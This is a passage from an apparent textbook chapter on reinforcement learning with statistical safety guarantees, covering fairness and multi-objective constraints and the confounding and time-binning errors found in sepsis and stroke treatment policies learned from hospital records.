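The insulin experiment simulated one patient at a time, measured one kind of harm and kept each patient's response to insulin constant. A hospital treats many groups of patients and has several aims at once, and its patient population changes from year to year. Since 2019, researchers have adapted the Seldonian design to handle each of these differences, mostly by changing what the safety test measures.

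### Fairness formulas for single decisions

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presented RobinHood, an algorithm for contextual bandit problems, where each person receives one decision. The user writes one or more fairness definitions as formulas, and RobinHood returns a policy only if that policy passes a safety test for every definition.

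Suppose a hospital wants neither of two groups to have a recovery rate below 80% of the other's. The algorithm uses importance weights to estimate each group's recovery rate under the candidate policy. It then calculates a confidence interval for each rate and works out the most extreme ratio the two intervals allow:

| Records | Group A's recovery rate | Group B's recovery rate | Lowest possible ratio | Output |
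|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 36–44% | 40–48% | 36/48 = 0.75 | NSF |
| Four times as many | 38–42% | 42–46% | 38/46 = 0.83 | Candidate |

The best estimate of the ratio is 0.91 in both rows. The original records fail the test because it assumes the worst about both groups at once. This is cautious, since both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. Each interval also gets only half of δ, so that the chance that either is wrong stays within δ. If an interval in the denominator includes zero, as it might for a rare outcome in a small group, the algorithm can't calculate a bound.

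In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, using data from their own user study, and on public datasets about German loan applicants and criminal reoffending. The tutoring constraints concerned the expected rewards of male and female students, while the loan test used well-known fairness definitions. In all three settings, RobinHood found policies that met the constraints and earned rewards competitive with other bandit algorithms. One conference reviewer noted that the other algorithms' failure rates approached RobinHood's as the data grew. As in the insulin study, the safety test seems to matter most when data are scarce.

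Another reviewer objected to calling the results "fair", because fairness also depends on how people build a model and where they use it. The reviewer thought the tutoring constraints might show only that the algorithm had learned well for each group. This criticism seems right. If one group of students starts far behind, a tutoring policy can meet a constraint on expected rewards and still leave that group behind.

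A third reviewer asked why the algorithm returns NSF when choosing at random would treat both groups alike. Random choice satisfies a constraint on how often each group receives something, but not a constraint on results if one group benefits more from the same treatment. Few hospitals would also accept random treatment as a fallback.

### No loss on any objective

RobinHood's method doesn't cover sequences of decisions. Satija and colleagues extended SPIBB, which keeps a policy close to present practice where data are thin, to sequential problems with several rewards. The user gives each reward a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted total. To protect users who choose bad weights, the new policy must also satisfy this condition:

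Pr( J_k(new) > J_k(old) − ζ for every objective k ) > 1 − δ

J_k is the expected return on objective k, and ζ is a small permitted shortfall. In each state, the algorithm compares every action with present practice on every objective. Here is an invented case in which doctors currently give each of three drugs to a third of patients:

| Drug | Survival score, relative to present practice | Kidney score, relative to present practice |
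|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −2 |
| Y | 0 | +1 |
| Z | −3 | +1 |

A user who puts all the weight on survival would give everyone X, which would lower the kidney score by 2 points. The extra condition forbids this. The best permitted policy keeps a third of patients on X and moves everyone on Z to Y, which raises the survival score by 1 and leaves the kidney score unchanged. Because the algorithm applies the condition in every state, it can't trade a small kidney loss in one state for a large gain in another, even if the totals for both objectives would improve.

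Satija and colleagues tested two algorithms: S-OPT, the SPIBB version, and H-OPT, which uses importance sampling and tests each of d objectives at δ/d. They used 100 random ten-by-ten grids in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, and set δ to 0.1. A method that maximised only the weighted total often did worse than the old policy on at least one objective, however much data it had. S-OPT and H-OPT kept their failure rates below 10% with as few as ten recorded attempts. The penalty-adjusting method of Le and colleagues often failed when data were scarce.

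This supports the algorithms better than their proofs do. S-OPT guarantees a shortfall of at most εv/(1 − γ), where ε limits how far the new policy may depart from the old one and v is the largest possible value. In the grid, where γ was 0.99 and reaching the goal earned 1,000 points, even an ε of 0.01 permits a shortfall of about that whole reward. H-OPT's proof has a different gap. The algorithm blends the old policy with a new one in up to ten proportions and picks the best blend that passes, but the researchers don't describe dividing δ among these repeated tests.

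They also applied the algorithms to records of 20,954 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The policies chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. One reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 whenever a policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for that state. These are the doubly robust estimates:

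| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weight on survival only, no constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Weight on survival only, S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, no constraints | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, S-OPT | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The constraints worked as intended when the weights were poorly chosen. Without them, the survival-only policy doubled the penalty incurred for rare treatments. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 722 of the 750 patient states, but this policy recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those 722, often at a high dose. S-OPT with equal weights recommended a vasopressor in 93 of them.

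The table also shows how cautious S-OPT can be. When the user cared only about survival, it returned a policy barely better than the clinicians', although the policy it returned for equal weights had a much higher estimated survival return and a lower penalty. H-OPT's survival-only result equals an estimate the paper gives for the clinicians, so H-OPT probably returned their policy unchanged. The constraints prevented a bad choice of weights from making things worse, but a large improvement still required good weights.

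Another option is to delete rare treatments from the records before learning. In a test that defined rare treatments as those seen fewer than 100 times, deletion cut the ordinary algorithm's estimated survival return to 11.3, compared with 86.8 using the separate penalty. All these figures come from off-policy evaluation, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

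### Effects that appear years later

Some harms take years to appear, such as the fall in credit scores after too much lending. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* presents ELF, an algorithm for training a classifier whose predictions influence people's later well-being. Its constraint for each group is:

g = τ − (average later outcome for the group under the new classifier)

The user might set τ to the group's average outcome under the old classifier, so that the new one must do at least as well. Earlier work required a formula for how each decision changes a person's future. ELF needs only records of what happened after the old classifier's predictions, and it reweights those records by importance sampling.

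This reweighting assumes that a prediction has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. The assumption could fail when people compete. For example, a training place may help someone find work when a town has 100 places, but help much less when it has 10,000.

The researchers tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted who would have a full-time job, and the constraints protected Black and white youths separately, with δ set to 0.1 for each. In the main experiment, ELF violated neither constraint in 500 trials for any amount of data. Existing fairness methods always violated the constraint for Black youths, and some always violated both.

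This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the later outcomes were synthetic. The researchers calculated them as:

outcome = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random number

The prediction is 1 for a job and 0 for no job, and the random number has a different average for each race. A group's average outcome can therefore rise only if the classifier predicts more jobs in that group. The constraint in effect forbids predicting jobs less often than before, and the other methods were not designed to follow it. The experiment is good evidence that ELF can enforce a constraint on recorded outcomes, but not about how predictions affect young people's lives.

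Using real outcomes would also mean relying on old data. To learn how a decision affects someone's savings two years later, a bank needs data on decisions made at least two years ago. ELF's guarantee assumes that nothing has changed since then, which the researchers acknowledge may be unreasonable.

### A different mix of patients

In 2022, Stephen Giguere and colleagues introduced Shifty, a family of algorithms for populations whose demographic make-up changes. According to *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, a reproduction study by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues based on the original code, the main claim is that Shifty can guarantee with high confidence that fairness constraints will hold after the change, without a loss in performance if there are enough training data.

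The user has to know which demographic groups are becoming more or less common, and either their new proportions or a range for each. Shifty also assumes that people within each group stay the same. Suppose a hospital wants the rate of severe low blood sugar among women to be no more than 2 percentage points above the rate among men. Under a new dosing policy, the rates are:

| Age | Men | Women |
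|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 3% | 8% |

If 20% of both sexes are 65 or over, women's average rate is 3.2% and men's is 2.2%, so the policy satisfies the constraint. If half of a new clinic's patients are 65 or over, the rates become 5% and 2.5%, and the policy violates the constraint. The algorithm can detect the violation by weighting each older patient in the records by 2.5 and each younger patient by 0.625. After reweighting, 1,000 records are only about as informative as 640 from the new clinic.

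If the hospital knows only that between 30% and 45% of the new patients will be older, the algorithm must plan for the worst value in that range. At 45% the gap is 2.25 points, so the policy should fail even though it would be acceptable at 35%. A wider range protects against more possibilities but leads to more NSF results. No range helps if the new clinic's older patients are also frailer than those in the records, because the algorithm assumes that patients within each age group are similar in both.

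### Patients who change over time

A person's response to the same treatment can also change over time. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, asked whether a new policy would outperform the old one in the future, rather than on average in the past. Suppose the new policy's advantage shrinks steadily from 5 points in the first month of records to −0.5 in the twelfth. Its average advantage is 2.25 points, so it might pass an ordinary safety test. But if the trend continues, it will be 2 points worse than the old policy by month fifteen.

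SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how well each policy would have performed in every past episode. It fits a trend to these estimates and extends it into the future. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of randomly chosen gaps between the estimates and the trend, then refits the trend. SPIN adopts a candidate policy only if the lower bound on its forecast performance is above the upper bound on the old policy's.

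Forecasting needs more data than averaging. With twelve equally noisy monthly estimates and a straight-line trend, a forecast for month fifteen has about 2.7 times the error of the average, so it needs roughly seven times as much data to be as precise.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the original, when the permitted rate was 5%:

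| Method | No change | Slow change | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test failed most when change was slow. Fast change made the estimates noisier and the test's margins wider, so the algorithm usually kept the original policy. Slow change left the margins narrow enough for bad policies to pass, so a clinic can't safely ignore gradual change.

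SPIN slightly exceeded the 5% limit at the two higher speeds. Its guarantee becomes exact only as the number of episodes approaches infinity, and it reuses test data so that it needs fewer records. In a simulation of diabetes patients whose sensitivity to insulin varied, SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%, while the ordinary test again failed much more often. In the recommender system experiment, when nothing changed, SPIN's improvement was about a quarter smaller than the ordinary test's.

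SPIN assumes that change is smooth and isn't caused by the policy itself. It therefore doesn't cover the sudden jump that a new treatment guideline could cause, or changes like the one in the lending simulation described earlier, where the women stopped applying for loans in response to the policy. Users also have to specify the form of the trend, although they can check how well it fits past data.

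### Testing language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the safety test to language models, which companies train partly by rewarding responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. These comparisons are used to train a *reward model* that scores helpfulness and a *cost model* that scores harm. HC-RLHF then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a limit. Finally, it generates responses to held-out prompts and uses a t-test to check their average cost against the limit.

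This test needs no importance weights, because researchers can run the candidate on new prompts and examine its responses before anyone relies on them. HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability in experiments with three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

"Safe" here means that the average score from the cost model is low enough. The confidence bound accounts for the chance that the held-out prompts are unusual, but not for errors in the cost model. If the cost model scores a harmful response as harmless, the test counts it as harmless too.

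The limit is also hard to interpret, because the cost model learns only which of two responses is more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged but could push every response over the limit. A limit on severe lows per 1,000 days doesn't have this problem. For the guarantee to mean much to a user, someone would have to compare the scores with actual examples of harm and set the limit accordingly.

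### Limiting the average rate of violations

The method in *Conformal Policy Control* can regulate a policy that a third party has already trained. It uses data from a trusted policy to limit how far the third party's policy may depart from the trusted one, so a hospital could use a supplier's dosing policy in a restricted form.

It limits the *expected* rate of violations, which is an average over the datasets a user might have collected. Suppose 100 hospitals each use their own data to regulate a policy, and a violation is a dangerous dose:

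| Result across 100 hospitals | Expected rate at most 10% | At least 95% probability that a hospital's rate is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 have a rate of 5%, 10 have a rate of 55% | Allowed, since the average is 10% | Forbidden, since 10 hospitals exceed 10% |
| 95 have a rate of 10%, 5 have a rate of 100% | Forbidden, since the average is 14.5% | Allowed, since only 5 hospitals exceed 10% |

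Neither promise implies the other. A limit on the expected rate suits a health service that wants to limit total harm across many hospitals. A single hospital has more reason to want the high-probability promise, because it has only one dataset and might end up among the ten with a rate of 55%. A much stricter limit on the expected rate could also give it that promise. If the expected rate is at most 0.5%, the probability that a hospital's rate reaches 10% is at most 0.5/10, or 5%.

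### The price of several constraints

Splitting δ equally among m constraints keeps the total chance of error within δ, because the probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most:

δ/m + δ/m + … + δ/m = δ

Statisticians call this a *union bound*, and it holds even when the errors are related. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ) in Hoeffding's margin, which grows very slowly with m. Protecting more groups is much more expensive, because each patient's record helps to test the constraint for only one group. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the candidate reduced harm by 0.08 on average and needed 937 unweighted records to pass. It assumes that δ is 0.05 in total, that the groups are of equal size and that the candidate helps them all equally:

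| Number of constraints | Records needed if all constraints cover the same patients | Records needed if each constraint covers a separate group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 937 | 937 |
| 2 | 1,153 | 2,306 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 1,656 | 16,560 |
| 20 | 1,873 | 37,460 |

Unequal group sizes make this worse. If the smallest of five groups contains 2% of patients, the hospital needs about 72,000 records to test that group properly. Dividing patients by sex, five ethnic groups and three age bands creates 30 groups, some of which may be tiny.

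These figures are enough for a candidate to pass only if its estimated effects match its true ones. A candidate also has to pass every test, and one with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Policies that help on every objective may also be rare. Satija and colleagues found that adding objectives hardly affected S-OPT's statistical margins, but with more than 17 objectives in the grid, both of their algorithms became very conservative and returning the old policy was the best choice.

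Enforcing even two constraints can require thousands of records. In the main foster-care experiment, ELF returned nothing with fewer than 1,000 records and returned a classifier 91% of the time with 4,096. It returned a classifier less often when predictions had little effect on later outcomes. Its classifiers were also less accurate with little data, at 83% with 1,000 records, compared with more than 90% for methods that ignored later outcomes.

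*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), whose examples include reminders to collect prescriptions, says RobinHood may be too conservative and hard to apply to large datasets. The second problem arises because RobinHood searches by trying many policies without using gradients. But the guarantee depends on the final test, so a designer can use a faster search. HC-RLHF, for example, uses gradient methods to train a language model with billions of parameters, then tests it on held-out prompts.

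The criticism of excessive caution is stronger. ELF had no violations in 500 trials, which suggests that its true failure rate was below about 0.6%, though its users had accepted 10%. A less cautious algorithm might have returned useful classifiers from fewer records and still met its guarantee. Raising δ wouldn't help much, since going from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the number of records Hoeffding's bound needs by only about 23%. Tighter bounds could reduce it more, especially for formulas that combine several estimates and use the worst-case value of each.

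## Sepsis and stroke policies learned from hospital records, and the errors found in them

The safety tests above work only if the records can be used to estimate accurately what would have happened under another policy. Experimenters can make this possible by choosing insulin settings at random. Hospital clinicians choose each treatment for a reason, and researchers have studied how this affects the estimates most closely in sepsis.

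Sepsis can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors traditionally give fluids through a vein until the fluids stop helping and then add vasopressors, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between the two is still debated. Too much of either can injure the patient. Doctors revise both doses many times over several days, so the problem seems well suited to reinforcement learning.

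### Building the AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system for this problem, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its data came from 17,083 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The researchers set aside a fifth of these patients (3,417) for testing.

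They cut each stay into four-hour blocks, and the average patient had about 14 of them. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. An action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible treatments. To build a model of how patients respond, the researchers counted how often each treatment in each state led to each next state:

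probability of next state = (times the treatment led to that state) / (times clinicians gave the treatment in the present state)

They left out treatments that clinicians had given only a few times in a state. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, and they chose the policy with the highest expected return in this model. Under this policy, patients would receive less fluid than clinicians had given, and more of them would receive low doses of vasopressors.

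The records contain less data on each combination of state and treatment than the number of patients suggests. There are 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations, and 17,083 patients with 14 blocks each supply an average of about 13 blocks per combination. Most of the blocks involve the common treatments.

The researchers evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling and a bootstrap confidence bound. They also compared recommended doses with actual ones in the 3,417 test patients and in 80,257 patients from a second American database. A news report, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, said the system had matched or beaten doctors' decisions 98% of the time after learning from about 100,000 patients. But most of those patients were in the second database, which was used for testing, and the system had not treated any of them. Later papers, including *Superhuman performance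 on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, made bolder claims from the same kind of evidence.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy as a further check. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but a model built from averages of what clinicians did should reproduce their average results. The check doesn't test the model's predictions for a different policy.

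A later rebuild suggests that the model may capture little about the effects of treatment. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built *ICU-Sepsis*, a simulator for comparing learning algorithms, in nearly the same way, but required about 20 examples of each treatment instead of five. A policy that chose treatments at random had a survival rate of 78%, the same as the estimated clinicians' policy. The best policy reached 88%. They warn against drawing medical conclusions from the simulator, and part of the gap between the best and random policies could be luck. If ten treatments all gave a 78% chance of survival and 20 patients received each one, the treatment with the best record would typically show a survival rate of about 91%.

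### Early objections and the reply

Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote some of the sharpest criticism, in a paper that appeared several months before the AI Clinician did. In that paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned sepsis policies from 19,275 MIMIC-III patients, again using four-hour blocks and 25 treatments.

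The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Minimal treatment had rarely been tried on them, so the algorithm estimated that it might work better.

The policies were also unstable, with recommended doses depending heavily on an arbitrary step in the data processing. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

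Importance sampling could not show which policy was best. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy would have given. Those 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Model-based evaluation was more precise but far too optimistic, giving the learned policy a value that was possible only if every patient survived and left intensive care within about a day.

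One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients who matched it were those whom clinicians had left untreated because they were not very ill. Plots of mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses were also unreliable evidence for the learned policy. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but Gottesman and colleagues got a similar U-shaped curve for random doses and for no treatment at all. Patients who received very large doses were the sickest and died more often, and their doses were far from almost any recommendation.

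*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* is a critique of the AI Clinician by Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019). They too found that a zero-drug policy usually scored better than the clinicians. They argued that four-hour blocks were too coarse for patients whose blood pressure can change in minutes, and objected to a policy that gave vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

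Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They accepted that four-hour intervals were coarse, but called them a first compromise between the available data and the need to follow rapid changes. They also cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. That trial makes the general direction of the advice more plausible, but it doesn't show that the particular dose recommended in each of 750 states is right.

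They also argued that the zero-drug result was irrelevant, because importance sampling had evaluated that policy on the healthiest patients and the AI Clinician recommended plenty of drugs. This answers only part of the objection, because any policy that departs from practice is scored on the unusual patients whose treatment happened to match it, and those patients can be unrepresentative without being the healthiest. In the same reply, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that clinicians gave more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, clinicians gave the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time.

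Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and that it might have learned some wrong decisions. They and their critics agreed that the evidence did not justify using it to treat patients, but disagreed about how much the evidence had established.

### How hidden severity reverses the answer

Confounding is the most serious objection to a safety guarantee. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with sepsis, half have severe cases and half have mild ones. Clinicians give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 35% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

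| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 145 (29%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

If the records omit severity, only the bottom row is visible, and the drug appears to raise mortality from 16% to 29%. An algorithm would therefore propose withholding it from everyone. It would predict that this policy lowers mortality from the current 22.5% to 16%, but mortality would actually rise to 25%.

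A Seldonian safety test doesn't catch this. Let g be the change in mortality, so that any value above zero is unacceptable. The true g is +0.025, but since half of all patients received the drug, importance sampling doubles the weight of the untreated and estimates g at −0.065. With δ at 0.05 and the Hoeffding bound described earlier, the test behaves like this:

| Held-out patients | Margin | Typical upper bound on g | Chance that the harmful policy passes |
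|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.109 | +0.044 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | +0.012 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.055 | −0.010 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | −0.041 | Almost 100% |

The user asked for a failure rate of at most 5%, but the test meets that limit only while it has too little data to approve anything. Because the data source is biased, adding records tightens the bound around the wrong value. Lowering δ only delays the failure, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't prevent it because it accounts for chance variation in the sample, not for bias in the source.

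If the records include severity, the problem disappears. An untreated severe patient gets a weight of 5, because only one in five severe patients went untreated, and an untreated mild patient gets 1.25. The estimated mortality without the drug is then (40 × 5 + 40 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 25%, which is correct.

Intensive care records include many signs of severity, so the bias in a real sepsis policy is probably smaller than in this example, but the records are incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that reinforcement learning models assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and gives the clinician's overall impression of the patient as an example of what goes unrecorded. Data processing can also hide a recorded confounder. When an algorithm sorts patients into 750 states, patients in the same state still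 differ in severity, and their doctors could see the difference.

An insulin pump avoids much of this difficulty because its software sets each dose from inputs that it also stores. Anyone with the log and the program can calculate how likely each dose was, and no unrecorded impression of the patient affects the dose unless the user overrides the pump. But someone still has to vary the doses, as Thomas and colleagues did at random in their simulated study. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug in the sepsis example, 20% of treated and 25% of untreated patients would have died, and the comparison would have been fair without any record of severity.

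Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tested whether information about clinicians' actions helped to predict changes in the severity of sepsis. In preliminary results, it made no significant difference. They suggest that the recorded treatments and outcomes are not diverse enough to learn from. There is little reason to trust a model to choose treatments if it predicts equally well without data on them.

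### When time blocks change the order of events

Dividing a hospital stay into time blocks can create a further error, even when the chart contains every relevant fact. Suppose a patient's glucose falls to 50 mg/dL at 9:00, a nurse stops the insulin at 9:10, and later readings are 120 and 160. If the block runs from 8:00 to noon, it includes all of these events, and its average glucose is a healthy 110.

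If the algorithm pairs that average with the insulin decision from the same block, it learns from readings taken after the decision. This error is called *look-ahead bias*, because the supposed reason for an action already includes its effects. The usual remedy is to pair each decision with measurements from the previous block. But then the nurse appears to have stopped the insulin because of readings between 4:00 and 8:00, and the low at 9:00 counts as part of what happened next. As a result, stopping insulin appears to lead to low blood sugar.

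*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) looked for such reversals in patients on continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same intensive care database. It identified glucose readings that were followed by a change in insulin. Grouping the records into time blocks reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs, and wider blocks made reversals more common. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

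To find out whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues simulated 30 people with type 1 diabetes, using the same family of simulators as Thomas and colleagues. A trained program stood in for a competent clinician and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals. The researchers kept one copy of the resulting records unprocessed, filled in a decision every ten minutes in another, and divided the other copies into two-hour or four-hour blocks. They trained three algorithms on each version and tested the learned policies on the virtual patients.

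Policies learned from four-hour blocks always did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies learned from the unprocessed records. Policies learned from two-hour blocks did better but never outperformed the clinician. Fitted Q-evaluation on the same blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, though its predictions were fairly accurate on unprocessed records. The error came from the blocks, which gave the evaluation method the same false sequence of events as the policy. An earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, found a similar loss of performance in a simple game where an agent must avoid lava.

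All the training sets came from the same simulated treatment, so the comparison isolates the effect of the processing, but it may exaggerate that effect. The time between decisions was random in the simulator, whereas real clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them. A hospital chart also has many other measurements that could partly make up for one blurred by the processing. The practice is widespread. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data into regular intervals, and 45 evaluated their policies only on old records.

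Shorter time blocks make sepsis policies harder to evaluate, though they seem an obvious improvement. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. A policy for one block length can't be scored directly on records divided into another, so they worked out rules for translating doses between block lengths. This let them test every policy on every version of the test data.

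On one-hour test data, the estimated survival rate was 96.3% for the two-hour policy and 93.3% for the eight-hour policy, compared with 94.1% for the clinicians. However, the 95% intervals for the two policies overlap (94.1% to 98.0% and 91.6% to 96.4%). On four-hour data, the one-hour and four-hour policies performed almost equally. The pattern also changed when Sun and Tang estimated the clinicians' policy differently during training. Their conclusion that one-hour and two-hour blocks work best overall is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak.

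Dividing records into shorter time blocks tracks patients more closely but leaves effectively far fewer of them for evaluating a policy, because importance sampling works poorly on long sequences of decisions. An 80-hour record contains ten decisions in eight-hour blocks and 80 in one-hour blocks. Out of roughly 2,750 test stays, the effective sample size for the more stable set of policies was between 306 and 341 on eight-hour data and between 26 and 50 on one-hour data.

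Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual decision times and using a *semi-Markov decision process*, which models the time until the next decision. A reward three hours away is then discounted for three hours, however many decisions fall in between. This avoids the artificial time blocks without adding decisions that nobody made.

### A second hospital can repeat the same mistake

The AI Clinician's test on a second database was stronger than most in the field because the patients came from many hospitals with different habits. But agreement between hospitals is weak evidence when they all share the same bias. In the earlier sepsis example, if doctors at a second hospital prescribed in the same way but only a fifth of their patients were severe cases, mortality would be 20% with the drug and 12% without it. The drug would again look harmful, which would seem to confirm the false finding.

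Differences in record-keeping make such tests even harder. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 free-text labels for one vasopressor in the second database, and many hospitals had not recorded infusion rates as they changed. They excluded hospitals whose data they doubted. They also selected patients somewhat differently, including only those whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission, because setting the time window for each patient was impractical in such a large database. These choices were sensible, but the test offers least reassurance about the hospitals with unusable records.

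A policy may also fail in a new setting or a later period for reasons unrelated to confounding. Patients in an emergency department are earlier in their illness and have had fewer tests, so a policy learned in intensive care would have to assign them to states defined by measurements they lack. The MIMIC-III patients were treated between 2001 and 2012, and a policy that improved on the care of that period might be worse than today's care.

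### A gain that vanished in a stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) traced how an ordinary evaluation can produce a convincing but false improvement. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used the 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Soon after admission and again at discharge, a policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin to lower cholesterol.

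The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Dividing by six puts it on a scale where one point of disability is worth about 0.167. Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate the difference in value between the learned policy and the physicians' decisions:

| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% interval | p |
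|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| With an added penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability score adjusted for baseline prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |

Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from facts known before treatment, then based the reward on how far the actual score fell below the prediction. A patient expected to score 4 who scores 3 now earns a positive reward, while one expected to score 1 who scores 1 earns zero. The original reward was higher for the second patient, so it favored any treatment that doctors prefer for mild strokes. Rhee calls this problem *reward-embedded confounding*.

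In the sepsis example, 145 treated patients died, compared with 153 predicted from severity alone, and 80 untreated patients died, compared with 72 predicted. Mortality was therefore 1.6 percentage points lower than predicted among treated patients and 1.6 points higher among untreated patients. The adjusted results correctly show that the drug helps, but they put the benefit at 3.2 points instead of the true 5, because the predictions for severe patients already assume that most of them get the drug. Rhee acknowledges this problem and estimates that the adjustment absorbed at most 27% of any true benefit from treatment. Correcting for that would still leave a very small gain.

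In theory, subtracting a fixed amount for each patient shouldn't change the estimated gain, because both policies are evaluated on the same patients and their values fall equally. The gain did change, so either the evaluation had not fully separated severity from treatment or the algorithm had learned a different policy from the new reward, and probably both. The adjusted three-month reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which makes the rows of the table harder to compare. A second test, using disability after one year, avoids this problem because its unadjusted reward had no such extras. Among 35,744 patients, the gain in that test fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004 after the adjustment.

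The study also casts doubt on a common defence against hidden confounding. An *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. In the sepsis example, where 29% and 16% of patients died, it is about 3, and severity easily exceeds that. Rhee's most impressive false gain had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only an extraordinary hidden factor could explain it. According to Rhee, the E-value didn't help because the bias came from severity that the registry had recorded. The figure is also questionable because Rhee derived it by dividing the gain by its standard error, so a larger sample would raise it even if the gain stayed the same.

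Importance sampling could not provide a useful independent check because its effective sample size was 0.21%, or about 94 of the 44,894 patients. Doctors gave 59% of patients the same type of treatment and gave some other types to fewer than 3%, so importance sampling puts very large weights on a few patients when a policy favours a rare treatment. Long patient histories can't explain the problem, since each patient had only two decisions. Estimating the policy's value from the learning algorithm's own predictions was worse, giving estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

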